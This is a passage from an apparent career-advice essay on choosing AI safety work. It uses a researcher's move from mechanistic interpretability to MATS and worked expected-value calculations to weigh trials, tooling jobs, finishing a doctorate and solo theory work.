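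Tan left for a project at MATS with Owain Evans, whose group studies how models behave after different kinds of training. The move gave him a mentor as well as a new subject. He called his new approach "prosaic interpretability", but one reader objected that it hardly looks at a model's internals. Tan changed his method more than his question, so someone unhappy in an area may not need to leave it entirely.

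Tan's judgement of the field has some outside support, since Nanda's team gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority about three months later. His judgement of his own fit applies only to him. Someone with the same results but a good mentor and a love of the mathematics might have been right to stay. Tan also agreed with a reader that short timelines were the crux, because mechanistic interpretability would be more attractive if it had decades to mature.

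He also learned less in the six months than he might have hoped about training or evaluating language models or writing code for large experiments, though he did learn to work fast and to avoid fooling himself. This is one person's experience, but it suggests asking before a trial which of the skills it would teach would still be useful if it failed.

### A procedure for deciding

Someone comparing real options can work through five steps:

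1. **Write the theory of change.** Describe how this particular project would reduce risk, one step at a time. "Interpretability helps us understand AI" is too vague to check.
2. **Name who would act on the result.** This could be a company's release team, a regulator or another researcher. Ask one of them whether they would use it.
3. **Ask who else would do the work, and when.** An employer can often say how strong the next candidate is and what would happen if the post stayed empty.
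4. **Run a short trial.** Choose a small piece of the real work and show it to someone who can judge it.
5. **Fix in advance what would make you switch.** Write down a result and a date, because it is easy to find reasons to continue after months of effort.

The value of a trial depends on how much time remains to use its result. Suppose the researcher in the first example doesn't know whether she is three times as productive as others in interpretability or typical, and thinks both are equally likely. Her expected value is 2 units a year in either interpretability or tooling. If she learns from a trial which is true, she can choose interpretability when it is worth 3 and tooling when it isn't, for an average of 2.5 units a year.

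Suppose the trial takes three months and produces nothing else of value. Over four years, she can expect 9.4 units with the trial and 8 without it. Over one year, she can expect 1.9 with it and 2 without, so she should skip it and start work. The trial is worthwhile if she expects more than 15 months of useful work. That threshold would rise to two and a half years for a six-month trial like Tan's and fall to ten weeks for an equally informative two-week trial.

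A two-week trial probably won't show whether someone can do research independently. Some of the people MATS Research interviewed said that even three months is often too short to distinguish an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision. But two weeks can show whether someone likes the work and makes reasonable progress.

### A software engineer with an offer to build tools

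An infrastructure job like METR's has a short theory of change. Better software lets evaluators run more tests in the limited time they have with a model, and they can then report any danger before the model is released. An engineer considering such a job can ask METR's evaluators what currently delays them.

The third step matters most here, because companies may build similar tools anyway. Suppose she would stay for 24 months, and the employer would otherwise hire someone 80% as productive three months later. That person would do the equivalent of 16.8 months of her work, so she adds 7.2 months. If the employer could hire someone 95% as productive after one month, she adds only about two months.

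She should probably accept if several outside groups would use the tool and the next candidate is either much weaker or would start much later. As a trial, she could build one small evaluation and ask an evaluator to run it. After six months, she might decide to leave if no outside group has used her software or if a company has released an equivalent.

Short timelines strengthen the case for accepting the job, because she can be useful almost immediately, but automation could weaken it. If agents can soon write software from a clear specification, she should make sure the job includes deciding what to build, reviewing the agents' work and isolating dangerous tests. An engineer with security experience should also consider security jobs, since *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* found very few programmes that train people for them.

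### A doctoral student with interpretability skills

The student already has a rare skill, so he would give up a lot by moving to ordinary evaluation engineering. He could stay in interpretability but choose a project whose results someone is waiting to use. For example, he could test on open models whether an existing tool predicts behaviour better than reading the transcript does, and the people who write safety reports could use the answer. If the tool does better, he can develop it further. If two such projects fail, he could try alignment experiments that use his knowledge of training.

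He also has to decide whether to finish his doctorate. Suppose he could leave now for a job where his work is worth 1 unit a year. If he stays for the two remaining years, his research is worth 0.5 a year, but his work afterwards is worth 1.4 a year because he can lead projects. Staying is better if he expects more than four and a half years of useful work from now. If his doctoral research is worth 0.9 a year, the threshold falls to two and a half years.

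80,000 Hours argues that fit usually matters more than timelines when deciding whether to do a doctorate, partly because a doctorate can include useful research and is easy to leave. But 80,000 Hours also considers transformative AI plausible by the end of the 2030s, and a student who expects it by 2029 has much less time to benefit from the degree. That student should leave for a good job that offers access to new models, particularly if their thesis has little to do with safety.

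Automated engineering would change his answer less. Experiments would take less work, leaving him more time to choose questions, which would help if he is good at choosing them. He has more reason to worry if he mainly enjoys writing the code.

### A theorist without a mentor

Theory may have the lowest replacement share of the three options, and Wentworth's argument that the field drifts towards easier problems is a reason to want more of it. But the chance of success is low, and there are few jobs. 80,000 Hours found that most junior theoretical roles are probably in universities. It also warns that many people struggle to learn without structure or a mentor.

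The theorist should therefore start small. One guide suggests spending six hours on eliciting latent knowledge, and giving up if they are among the worst hours of the week. 80,000 Hours suggests a longer trial: 10–100 hours reading about a topic, then another 10–100 hours trying to come up with new ideas. The theorist could then send a short write-up to three researchers and ask what is wrong with it. A specific criticism is useful even if it refutes the idea, because it shows that someone can give the feedback a mentor would.

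If one of the researchers offers regular supervision, the theorist should probably continue for a few months. If nobody thinks the work is worth pursuing, or nobody replies to repeated requests, a supervised job in experimental alignment or evaluation is a better choice than years of working alone. Theoretical skills are useful in those jobs too, particularly for interpreting test results. 80,000 Hours also describes a route back into theory, in which someone first learns to lead experimental research.

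This supervised post is more attractive if timelines are short, and would be less attractive during a long international pause. Automation could also favour theory for a time, because AI agents are best at problems with a measurable score. But a theorist who gets feedback only from an AI system still needs a person who can tell when both the theorist and the system are wrong.
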